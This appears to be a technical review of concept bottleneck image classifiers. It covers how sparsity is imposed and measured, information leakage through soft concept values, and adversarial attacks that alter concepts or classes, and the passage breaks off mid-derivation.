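# Sparsity in Concept Bottleneck Models: Effects on Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness

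## How a concept bottleneck model works and how it can be attacked

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning classifier that works in two stages. The first stage takes an input, usually an image, and estimates how strongly it shows each concept on a fixed list, such as "red breast" or "bone spur". The second stage uses those estimates alone to pick a class, such as a bird species or a grade of arthritis. The estimates form a layer called the bottleneck, because everything the second stage receives must pass through it. Each number in this layer corresponds to a named concept, whereas the numbers in an ordinary deep network's intermediate layers have no names.

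Researchers had built classifiers of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, before the name existed, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by resizing one layer of a standard network to have one unit per concept and training those units to match concept labels. A person can then read the concept values and overwrite them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the scan, she can correct that value and let the model recompute its grade. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention.

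Many later designers have also pushed the model to rely on only a few concepts, which is called sparsity. Its effects depend on how the model's two stages divide the task.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the input is a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red songbird with a pointed crest. This example uses invented numbers, and has only three concepts and two species to keep the arithmetic short. The first stage, the concept predictor, turns the pixels into three values between 0 and 1, one for each concept. The second stage, the head, computes a score for each species by multiplying each value by a weight, then adding the results and a constant called the bias.

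| | Red breast | Crested head | Black wings | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | | |
| Weight for cardinal | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Weight for scarlet tanager | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The cardinal's score is 3.0 higher than the tanager's. This gap between the predicted class's score and a competitor's is called the margin. The same table shows how each concept contributed to it. The crest added 2.4 (0.8 times 3) to the cardinal's score and subtracted 1.6 from the tanager's. The red breast added 0.9 to both, so it didn't affect the margin.

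Let $x$ be the image, $g$ the concept predictor and $c = g(x)$ the vector of $k$ concept values. A linear head computes the class scores as $Wc + b$, where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ holds the biases. The model predicts the class with the highest score. Koh and colleagues used a linear head for birds and a small three-layer network for knee X-rays, but most work on sparsity and attacks assumes a linear head because its weights are easy to read and its margins easy to calculate. Notation varies between papers. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) uses $f$ for the concept predictor and $g$ for the head, the reverse of Koh's usage.

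The concept values need not lie between 0 and 1 either. In two of the three training schemes below, Koh's bird models pass raw scores (logits) to the head rather than probabilities. A person reading the model usually sees a yes or no for each concept, while the head receives a number with many decimal places. Many of the problems with CBMs come from this difference.

### Three ways to train it, and where the concepts come from

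Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. In independent training, the concept predictor learns to match the concept labels, and the head is trained separately on the true concept labels, although at test time it receives predicted ones. Sequential training fits the concept predictor first, then trains the head on the predictor's outputs. Joint training fits both stages at once, minimising the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the result is an ordinary classifier in which one layer's units are named after concepts but hardly trained to match them. With a very large $\lambda$, it approaches the sequential model.

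The training method affects accuracy. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, the joint model 19.9%, and a standard network with no concept training 17.5%. The joint model comes closer to the standard network because training can adjust its concept values to improve the class prediction, but those values may then no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

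All three schemes need someone to label concepts, which is slow and expensive. Later versions use other models instead. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, then deleted answers that were too long, too similar to a class name or too similar to one another. To get concept values, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and trained each bottleneck unit to rise and fall with CLIP's score for its concept. The resulting lists can include concepts that aren't visible in a picture, such as "loud music". Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, therefore ran an object detector over the training images and kept only the concepts it could locate in at least one image.

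When concepts take almost no effort to produce, designers can choose how many to use. The models built by Oikarinen and colleagues use between 128 concepts, for a ten-class problem, and 4,505, for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

### The bird dataset behind most of the results

Most experiments on CBMs use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A single non-expert crowdworker labelled each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels are noisy because workers may disagree on, for example, whether a belly is red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled as having black wings, then all of them are given that label. They then dropped any attribute present in fewer than ten species, leaving 112 concepts.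 Most later papers use the same processing.

Every image of a species now carries the same 112 labels, including labels for a tail or a leg that the photograph does not show. No two species share a full set, so the labels alone identify the species. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) gave a simple linear classifier the true labels without the image, and it identified the species correctly every time. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead trained classifiers on the original annotations for each photograph, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy.

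Saralajew and colleagues also found that the species-wide labels agree with the per-photograph marks on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, while Koh's models match the species-wide labels about 97% of the time. A model that reported only what is visible should not match them that often, so Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the species first and then fill in its typical concepts. Some of the disagreement comes from crowdworker error, and a more careful observer might well score above 82%. But restricting the comparison to marks the workers felt certain about raises agreement only to 84%, so such error probably does not explain the gap.

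Results on CUB are also harder to compare because studies use different concepts and species. Oikarinen and colleagues used 211 machine-written concepts, and Sridhar used all 312 attributes but only 15 of the species.

### What an attacker can change, and by how much

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three common ways to measure how small:

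- The largest change to any one coordinate, written $L_\infty$. Under this limit an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than a set amount.
- The Euclidean length of the change, written $L_2$, which can stay low when many pixels each move a little.
- The number of coordinates changed, written $L_0$. Here an attacker may alter a few pixels as much as he likes.

The three measures can rank the same attacks differently. In the cardinal example, an attacker who can change the concept values directly could bring the margin to exactly zero by lowering "crested head" by 0.6, or by lowering it by 0.3 and raising "black wings" by 0.3. The first attack changes one coordinate and has length 0.6. The second changes two, but its length is only 0.42 and its largest single change is only 0.3. An attacker limited in the number of coordinates would choose the first, while one limited in length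 or largest single change would choose the second. So a claim that sparse models are harder to attack means little unless it specifies the measure.

A concept-space attack changes the concept values directly. A pixel-space attack changes the image so that the concept predictor outputs the values the attacker wants, which may be much harder than changing them directly or may be easy. Researchers usually assume, as Carlini and Wagner do, that the attacker knows every weight in the network. A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness because it shows that a change of that size can alter the prediction. A lower bound requires a proof that no change smaller than a given size, called the certified radius, alters the prediction.

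A model's attack surface is the set of quantities an attacker can change, together with the influence each has on the output. Sridhar argues that the bottleneck enlarges this surface, and gives the example of an attacker who changes the prediction from hawk to crane by switching "curved beak" to "straight beak". This is true if the attacker can change the concept values directly, for instance through the controls that let an expert correct them. An attacker who can change only the image has the same pixels to work with as before, but can now aim to falsify the concepts as well as the class, because people read both.

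### Three different goals

The familiar goal of an attack is to change the predicted class. In the toy model, the attacker must close the margin of 3.0 and does not care how this changes the concepts.

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) studies attacks that change the reported concepts while keeping the predicted class the same. The attacks erase concepts that the model had reported, introduce ones it had not, or do both, under an $L_\infty$ limit on the changes to the pixels. This can be trivial in the cardinal example. If the attacker lowers "red breast" from 0.9 to 0.1, both class scores fall by 0.8 and the margin stays at 3.0, so the model still predicts a cardinal but no longer reports a red breast. On a knee X-ray, the same kind of attack could add a severe bone spur to the explanation without changing the predicted grade,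 and Sinha and colleagues point out that a doctor might prescribe drugs or even surgery as a result.

The reverse goal is to change the class and keep the reported concepts. This is possible because the class depends only on the concepts but is computed from their decimal scores, while the reported concepts show only whether each score passes a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and an attack lowers "crested head" from 0.8 to 0.51 and raises "black wings" from 0.1 to 0.49. The reported concepts are still red breast, crest and no black wings, but the cardinal's score is now 1.45 and the tanager's 1.85, so the prediction changes from cardinal to tanager. Opsahl and Antun built a pixel-space attack along these lines. It searches for a change of class in the usual way, but cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible whenever a concept is about to cross its threshold. It succeeded on 57.4%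 of the CUB test images.

A defence against one of these attackers may not work against another, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the attacker's goal as well as the measure of perturbation size.

### Information leakage

The same decimal values cause a problem even without an attacker. In information leakage, they carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names describe. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", because the team helps it predict the class "male". Anyone reading the explanation would think that age had affected the prediction.

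*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage formally. Let $C_i$ be the true label of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the class. Task leakage occurs when $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The paper gives a matching definition for when $\hat{C}_i$ holds more information about another concept than $C_i$ does.

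*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested single-concept models that graded knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. For one of the ten concepts, a predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error of 0.78. A jointly trained model with only that concept in its bottleneck had an error of 0.45, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten. The joint model was clearly passing much more information through its one unit than the concept contains. Sequential training gave an error of 0.75, close to that of the predictor given the true value.

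Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a fault, because real concept lists nearly always lack something the task requires. For example, a list used to recognise reptiles might omit "scales". A model that leaks nothing must then be inaccurate. This is a reasonable argument for allowing leakage when accuracy matters, but it is weaker when the goal is to understand why the model made a decision.

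### What designers expect from using few concepts

Using fewer concepts is expected to make a model easier to understand. Oikarinen and colleagues trained heads with only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, citing earlier evidence that people find sparse layers easier to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues object to dense heads because every decision involves the whole list of concepts, and they propose a metric, the Number of Effective Concepts, that counts the weights each class uses. A sum of 4,505 terms is too long for anyone to read, but a shorter one helps only if each score measures the concept it is named after, and leakage puts that in doubt.

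The other expectation is that fewer concepts make a model harder to attack. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, note a common belief that interpretability promotes robustness, and conflicting results from those who have tested it. Sridhar ties the belief to sparsity in particular, reporting that the models that took larger perturbations to fool had sparser concepts. A simple argument supports this for a linear head. If a concept has zero weight for both of two classes, changing it cannot change the margin between them, so each weight set to zero leaves the attacker one fewer option. This assumes that the other weights stay the same, but a head trained to use fewer concepts may well rely more on each one it keeps.

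## Three ways to make a bottleneck sparse, and how each is counted

A concept bottleneck model can use few concepts in total, per class or per input. A bird classifier with 112 concepts and 200 species has a vocabulary size of 112 and a head with 22,400 weights. If training sets all but 1,000 of those weights to zero, the head has weight sparsity. Each species then depends on five concepts on average, though every concept may still affect some species. If only ten of the 112 units are non-zero for a given photograph, the bottleneck has activation sparsity, whatever the weights are. A model can have a small vocabulary, sparse weights or sparse activations without having the other two.

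| Property | What is small | Usual way to impose it | Usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vocabulary | Concepts in the bottleneck | Select a subset before training the head | Number of concepts |
| Weight sparsity | Non-zero head weights per class | Elastic-net penalty on the head | Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) |
| Activation sparsity | Non-zero units per input | L1 penalty or top-k rule on the units | Average number of active units |

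A small vocabulary makes it easier to vet every concept before deployment. Weight sparsity shortens the description of a class, and activation sparsity shortens the list of concepts the model reports for one image.

### Choosing fewer concepts

A designer can shorten the list of concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) reports that 16 learned attributes classified birds about as accurately as CUB's 312 human-defined attributes.

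Picking the concepts that best predict the class one by one would waste space, because many of them overlap. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, rank concepts by relevance minus redundancy instead. If $S$ is the set already on the list and $y$ is the class, the next concept is the one that maximises

$$I(c_j;y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} I(c_j;c_s),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Once "red breast" is on the list, "red chest" scores poorly because it repeats what the model already has, and a beak shape may come next. The model has several heads, one reading the first 8 concepts, one the first 16 and so on, so a user can choose the vocabulary size after training.

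Chen and colleagues want a short list of concepts because an expert who corrects a model must check them. They prove that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size if the chance of needing to go a level deeper falls fast enough. If each level doubles the number of concepts, that chance must halve from one level to the next. On CUB, they fitted a factor of 0.96 rather than 0.5. If that factor applies per level, as it does in the theorem, the number of checks on CUB would grow almost in proportion to the vocabulary size rather than with its logarithm.

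*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pool of thousands of unnamed candidate concepts and an ordinary classifier that serves as a teacher. Each round, the method finds the part of the teacher's output that the current concepts fail to reproduce, then adds the candidate that best accounts for it. The final sets were 16 to 60 times smaller than the full pool of active candidates on five of six image datasets, and accuracy was close to or above the teacher's.

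A task with few classes can still need many concepts. On three of the datasets, with 10 to 20 classes each, the model needed at most 27 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy. On ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven classes, it needed 135. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher.

They also train the head on concept lists cut off at random lengths, so that it works with any number of concepts from the top of the list. The model can then stop adding concepts once its confidence reaches a chosen level. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear. The number of concepts it uses varies by image, while the vocabulary stays the same.

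### Penalising the weights in the head

Many designers keep a long list of concepts and make the head sparse. They train it to minimise the elastic-net loss, which adds a penalty on the weights to the ordinary classification error:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CE}(Wc_i+b,\;y_i)\;+\;\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|W\|_2^2+\alpha\,\|W\|_1\right]$$

Here $c_i$ holds the concept values for training image $i$, and $y_i is its true class. CE is cross-entropy, an error measure that falls as the model gives more probability to the right class. $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 part), and $\|W\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares (the L2 part). $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the mix, often at 0.99, which makes the penalty almost pure L1. Designers first rescale every concept to have mean zero and variance one. Otherwise a concept with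 large values could affect the output through a small weight, which would be penalized less.

The L1 part produces exact zeros because its penalty per unit of weight stays the same however small the weight becomes. Suppose that moving one weight away from zero lowers the classification error by 0.03 per unit, and that $\lambda$ is 0.05. A pure L1 penalty adds 0.05 per unit, which is more than the reduction in error, so the best value is exactly zero. A pure L2 penalty adds 0.05 times the weight per unit, which is almost nothing near zero, so the weight grows until the penalty per unit equals the reduction in error per unit. This happens at 0.6 if the reduction per unit stays constant. An L2 penalty therefore makes weights smaller but rarely removes one. It also makes the solution unique and tends to bring closely correlated concepts into the head together.

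Ordinary training software copes badly with the sharp corner that the L1 penalty has at zero. Most of the sparse heads in this literature come from a purpose-built solver, GLM-SAGA, by Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. Each of its steps first adjusts the weights to reduce the classification error, then applies

$$w\;\leftarrow\;\frac{\operatorname{sign}(w)\,\max(|w|-\gamma\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)},$$

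where $\gamma$ is the step size. The numerator moves every weight towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero. If that amount is 0.1, weights of 0.85, −0.3 and 0.06 become 0.75, −0.2 and 0. The denominator comes from the L2 part and is barely above one when $\alpha$ is 0.99.

GLM-SAGA solves the problem for a series of penalty strengths. It starts with $\lambda$ high enough that every weight is zero and only the biases remain. It then lowers $\lambda$ to a thousandth of that value in 100 steps, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and starts each fit from the previous solution. As the penalty falls, concepts enter the head roughly in order of usefulness. The result is a series of heads from empty to nearly dense, from which the designer can choose. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. Fitting a full series on 50,000 images, with 2,048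 features per image, took 33 minutes on a GPU, compared with nearly 13 hours for an established solver on a CPU.

The heads along the path rarely have exactly the target number of weights, so Srivastava and colleagues pick the closest one and delete its smallest weights until the count matches.

### Limiting how many units are active

Activation sparsity comes mostly from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into unit values $h$, setting any negative value to zero, and its decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat a$. Training minimises

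$$\|a-\hat a\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1 .$$

This L1 penalty yields zeros for the same reason as the one on the head, but it acts on the unit values for each input rather than on weights that all inputs share. It controls the number of active units only indirectly, so a designer has to find $\lambda$ by trial and error, counting the active units each time. It also weakens the units that remain active.

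A top-k rule sets the number of active units directly: it keeps the $k$ largest values for each input and sets the others to zero. (Here $k$ is the number of units kept, not the vocabulary size.) A blank wall therefore gets as many active units as a crowded street. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a looser version, batch top-k, which sets the average number per input instead. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch holds a busy image with unit values of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 and a simple one with values of 2, 1, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary top-k keeps two units for each image. Batch top-k keeps the four largest values overall, which gives three units to the busy image and one to the simple one. When the model is in use, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one image does not depend on the others in its batch.

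The choice of $k$ affects how well the units match concepts people recognise. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares dictionaries of 1,024 units with $k$ set between 8 and 128. On CUB, the match with human-labelled concepts was best at 16 or 32 active units, with no gain from reducing 16 to 8 and a sharp fall above 32. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes, the match held steady up to 32 and then fell.

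A bottleneck can also have sparse activations without an SAE. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) place images and concept names in a curved space where each concept has a cone, wide for general concepts and narrow for specific ones. A concept's value is zero if the image lies outside its cone, and increases the further inside the image lies. They then fit an elastic-net head, so their model has both activation sparsity and weight sparsity.

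### Taking the concepts from a trained network

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to choose the concepts. Concept lists written in advance can omit what the task needs or include things no photograph can show, so the paper's model, M-CBM, uses concepts that an ordinary image classifier has already learned.

An SAE with an L1 penalty first splits the classifier's internal activations into separate units. On average, 7.7 of 512 units were active per image on CUB, and 39 of 8,192 on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues discard units that are almost never active, after checking that removing them hardly affects the classifier. For each remaining unit, they show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not, and ask for a short description that avoids class names. They merge descriptions that mean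 nearly the same thing, which leaves 278 concepts for CUB, 73 for ISIC and 2,648 for ImageNet. GPT-4.1 then marks each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images, which costs 14 cents per concept. Finally, they train a new concept predictor on those labels and train a sparse head with GLM-SAGA.

Using the SAE's own units as the bottleneck would have avoided the labelling, but a unit's name is only a guess at what the unit responds to. The new predictor at least learns from labels for the named concept. The finished model is sparse in its head but does not inherit the SAE's activation sparsity, because the new predictor almost never gives a concept a score of exactly zero.

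### Two ways to count the concepts behind a decision

Researchers used to compare CBMs by accuracy alone, although one model might use five concepts per class and another several hundred. Srivastava and colleagues designed the Number of Effective Concepts to put them on the same footing. With $R$ classes and $K$ concepts, it is the average number of non-zero head weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\{W_{rj}\neq 0\},$$

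where the bracketed term is 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise.

A designer can reach a given NEC by shrinking the vocabulary or by making the weights sparse, and the two approaches can give very different accuracy. In a dense head, every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 means that the entire model has five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested a dense-headed model, LM4CV, on ImageNet, where five concepts had to separate a thousand classes, and its accuracy was 3.8%. Their own model, VLG-CBM, kept a large vocabulary and used a sparse head. It reached 59.7% at the same NEC and with the same underlying image network.

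De Santis and colleagues object that a fixed NEC allows too few concepts for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows 15 non-zero weights, so the whole model can use at most 15 concepts, whereas a thousand classes would allow 5,000 weights. Yet a single class may need many concepts because its members look different from one another. ImageNet's pineapple pictures, for example, show both peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field. A model might need different concepts for each, even though a few are enough for any one picture.

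Their alternative, the Number of Contributing Concepts, looks at individual decisions. The contribution of concept $j$ to class $r$ for image $i$ is the size of its value times its weight, $u^{(i)}_{j,r}=|c^{(i)}_j W_{rj}|$. For each image and class, they sort the contributions from largest to smallest, written $u_{(1)}, u_{(2)}$ and so on, and count how many it takes to cover a share $\tau$ of the total. NCC is the average of that count over all $N$ images and $R$ classes:

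$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau=\frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{s=1}^{m}u^{(i)}_{(s),r}\ \ge\ \tau\sum_{j=1}^{K}u^{(i)}_{j,r}\Big\}$$

Suppose four concepts contribute 2, 1, 0.05 and 0.05 to a class, and all other weights are zero. The class has four non-zero weights, so it counts four towards NEC. The two largest contributions make up 3 of the total 3.1, or 96.8%, so the class counts two towards NCC at the 95% level.

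The contributions that NCC leaves out can still change the predicted class when scores are close. If all four contributions in the example are positive and the bias is zero, the class scores 3.1 and beats a rival class that scores 3.05. Without the two smallest contributions, the rival would win. NEC avoids this problem because it counts every weight that can affect the score.

De Santis and colleagues prove that the two counts agree at $\tau=1$, provided that no concept value is exactly zero. This assumption is safe for their model but not for one with activation sparsity, where a class may have five non-zero weights while only two of those five concepts are active in a given image. NEC counts weights, although Uyterlinde and colleagues describe it as a budget of active concepts. The number of concepts active for an image may be higher or lower than the NEC.

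De Santis and colleagues trained M-CBM under each limit, which gives some idea of how much the choice matters.

| | CUB (200 classes) | ISIC (7 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts available | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Concepts in use at NEC = 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| Concepts in use at NCC = 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
| Accuracy at NEC = 5 | 72.54% | 69.38% | 71.23% |
| Accuracy at NCC = 5 | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |

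ISIC, the seven-class task, loses the largest share of its concepts under NEC and gains the most accuracy from the switch, as the objection predicts. Some gain was likely on every dataset, since five concepts at the 95% level is a looser limit than five weights. Under balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common diagnoses equal importance, the gain on ISIC shrinks to 1.2 points, about the same as on CUB. The objection is logically sound, but this experiment supports it only modestly.

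### What a limit of five costs in accuracy

The next table compares M-CBM at an NCC of 5 with the unrestricted classifier it came from and with three earlier designs under the same limit. The label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses machine-written concepts. DN-CBM uses SAE units from CLIP directly as its bottleneck, and its figures are for the better of two CLIP versions. The VLG-CBM row shows De Santis and colleagues' own variant. They left out the original, which looks for a concept only in images of the classes it belongs to, because it reached nearly full accuracy even with random words as concepts. Their variant looks for every concept in every image, which for ImageNet would have taken about 300 days on a single graphics card.

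| Accuracy at NCC = 5 | CUB | ISIC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted classifier | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM variant | 69.12% | 64.55% | not run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |

M-CBM loses 3 points on CUB and 4 on ImageNet, while the label-free model loses 19 and 14. The strict limit probably accounts for less than half of M-CBM's loss. Averaged over six limits from 5 to 30, its accuracy rises only to 74.18% on CUB and 73.64% on ImageNet, still well below the unrestricted classifier. The rest of the loss presumably comes from replacing the classifier's internal features with named concepts. The label-free model depends much more on having many concepts to add up. Its average on CUB over the same limits is 71.09%, 13 points above its result at a limit of 5.

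M-CBM's small loss of accuracy also depends on GPT-4.1. When an open-source model did the naming and labelling instead, accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell by about 2 points on CUB but by 15 on ImageNet, to 56.76%. The open-source model gave many units similar, generic names, so more of them were merged and only 1,768 concepts remained.

Other designs lose far more accuracy when NEC is limited. The cone-based model of Uyterlinde and colleagues reaches 58.1% on ImageNet with no limit, 44.2% at an NEC of 20 and 17.9% at an NEC of 5, where M-CBM reaches 71.23%. M-CBM's concepts come from a network already trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, so its head has less to combine. The cone-based model relies on a general-purpose network for matching images with text.

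### Whether the short list is the whole explanation

A designer could instead train a head with no limit on the number of weights and show users only the five most important concepts. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB in 2024 by keeping each class's five largest weights, setting the others to zero and counting how many predictions changed. In VLG-CBM, which was trained at an NEC of 5, 0.12% of predictions changed, or about seven of some 5,800 test images. These few could change because an NEC of 5 is an average, and some classes have more than five weights. In three models trained without the limit, the share was 49.21% for the label-free CBM, 81.40% for LaBo and 98.34% for LM4CV.

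With a low count, therefore, a user who has seen the five concepts has seen nearly everything that determined the head's class scores. The result for the label-free CBM suggests that 25 to 35 weights per class is still too many. That range was the model's design target, and five concepts still misrepresented about half of its decisions.

The four models in that test also differ in their concepts and training, so the limit on weights may not explain the whole gap. An earlier experiment by Wong and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting a dense head and a sparse head to the same features of the same ImageNet network, though these features were the network's internal units, not named concepts. When they kept only each class's ten largest weights, the dense head's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%, while the sparse head's fell only from 72.2% to 69.8%. When they instead removed those ten,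 the dense head still reached 55.2%, but the sparse head dropped to 10.8%. The dense head had spread its evidence so widely that neither part was essential. But on a set of scenes with ten classes, the dense head did just as well with its top ten features as with all 2,048.

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could use the shorter list. They showed crowdworkers pictures representing five features that a head used for a class, along with their weights, but not the class name. The workers then picked which of three photographs they thought the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse head and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

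## Why a low concept count does not rule out hidden information

Suppose a concept bottleneck model must sort handwritten digits into odd and even using only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If the data contain no 3s or 4s, both concepts are false for every image, and the model should do no better than guessing. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) trained such a model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it was right 67.3% of the time. When they rounded each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head, accuracy fell to 50.5%.

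In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to predict whether a digit was odd or even, and got 69% accuracy. They trained the concept predictor first, without telling it which digits were odd, so training did not reward it for encoding parity. It put every image on the "no" side of each concept, but at different distances from the boundary, and the concept value depends on that distance. One digit might get 0.001 and another 0.0001. These distances followed the shapes of the digits. The value for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts parity 86% of the time.

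Neither team used a linear head, which might have extracted less information from the same two numbers. Still, the model extracted a good deal of information from only two irrelevant concepts.

### Leaving out a concept does not remove its information

A smaller concept vocabulary can make leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the class is "yes" if at least two concepts are true. They then left the third concept out of the bottleneck. A model given only the true values of the other two can't exceed 75% accuracy. Those two agree half the time, which determines the class. Otherwise the class depends on the missing concept, and the model has to guess.

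Jointly trained models with only those two units exceeded 90%, provided that the penalty for concept errors was not too strong. Training had encoded information about the missing concept in the decimal values of the other two. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Each of the two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. In a model with all three concepts, the same two units predicted the third with an AUC of about 0.65. Removing a unit from the bottleneck therefore made the remaining ones carry more information about a concept they were not named for.

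This is a toy problem, but real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and shortening them makes them less complete. The effect should be weaker under sequential training, where the class labels cannot influence the concept values.

### Rounding the values

Lockhart and colleagues attribute leakage entirely to soft values, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they are right, rounding those values to 0 or 1 eliminates it. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic because of an experiment with meaningless concepts. They treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, cut that space in two at random, and defined a concept as being on one side of the cut. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

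| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard (0 or 1) values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Using few concepts and rounding their values both help here, but five meaningless yes-or-no answers still gave 72% accuracy, because together they narrow down where an image lies. This isn't leakage under Espinosa Zarlenga's formal definition, because the hard values contain exactly the information in the concept labels, and those labels happen to predict the class. A model can therefore have no leakage in the formal sense and still explain nothing.

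Rounding also discards uncertainty that reflects real ambiguity. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, one class consisted entirely of cases where the concept was ambiguous. A model with rounded values scored 51.9% on it. They raised this to 95.2% by running the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the rounded results. The same method stayed at 50.2% on the parity task, so it did not reintroduce the leak there. However, the average is a decimal number and might leak information on a harder task.

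Most of the sparse models in the previous section do not round their concept values to yes or no. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a typical example. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of that design drops sharply when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. In a model with rounded values, the same replacement raises accuracy. Some of the drop may occur because the head was trained on continuous values and then received yes-or-no values, but a head that depended only on the named concepts should become more accurate when their values are corrected.

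### With enough concepts, a random bottleneck loses nothing

Most recent CBMs start from an existing image network that turns each picture into a vector $z$ of $d$ features. For ResNet-18, a small network common in work on CUB, $d$ is 512. The bottleneck computes $k$ concept values as $c = Mz$, where $M$ is a $k$-by-$d$ matrix that training normally adjusts until the values match the concepts. Srivastava and colleagues prove a general result about the meaningless concepts produced when a designer instead fills $M$ with random numbers from a normal distribution and never trains it.

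Now take any class score that a linear classifier could compute directly from the features, $w^\top z + b$, and let a linear head on the random concepts imitate it as closely as possible. The expected squared error $E(k)$, averaged over images and over random choices of $M$, satisfies

$$E(k)\;\le\;\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|_2^2 & \text{if } k<d,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d.\end{cases}$$

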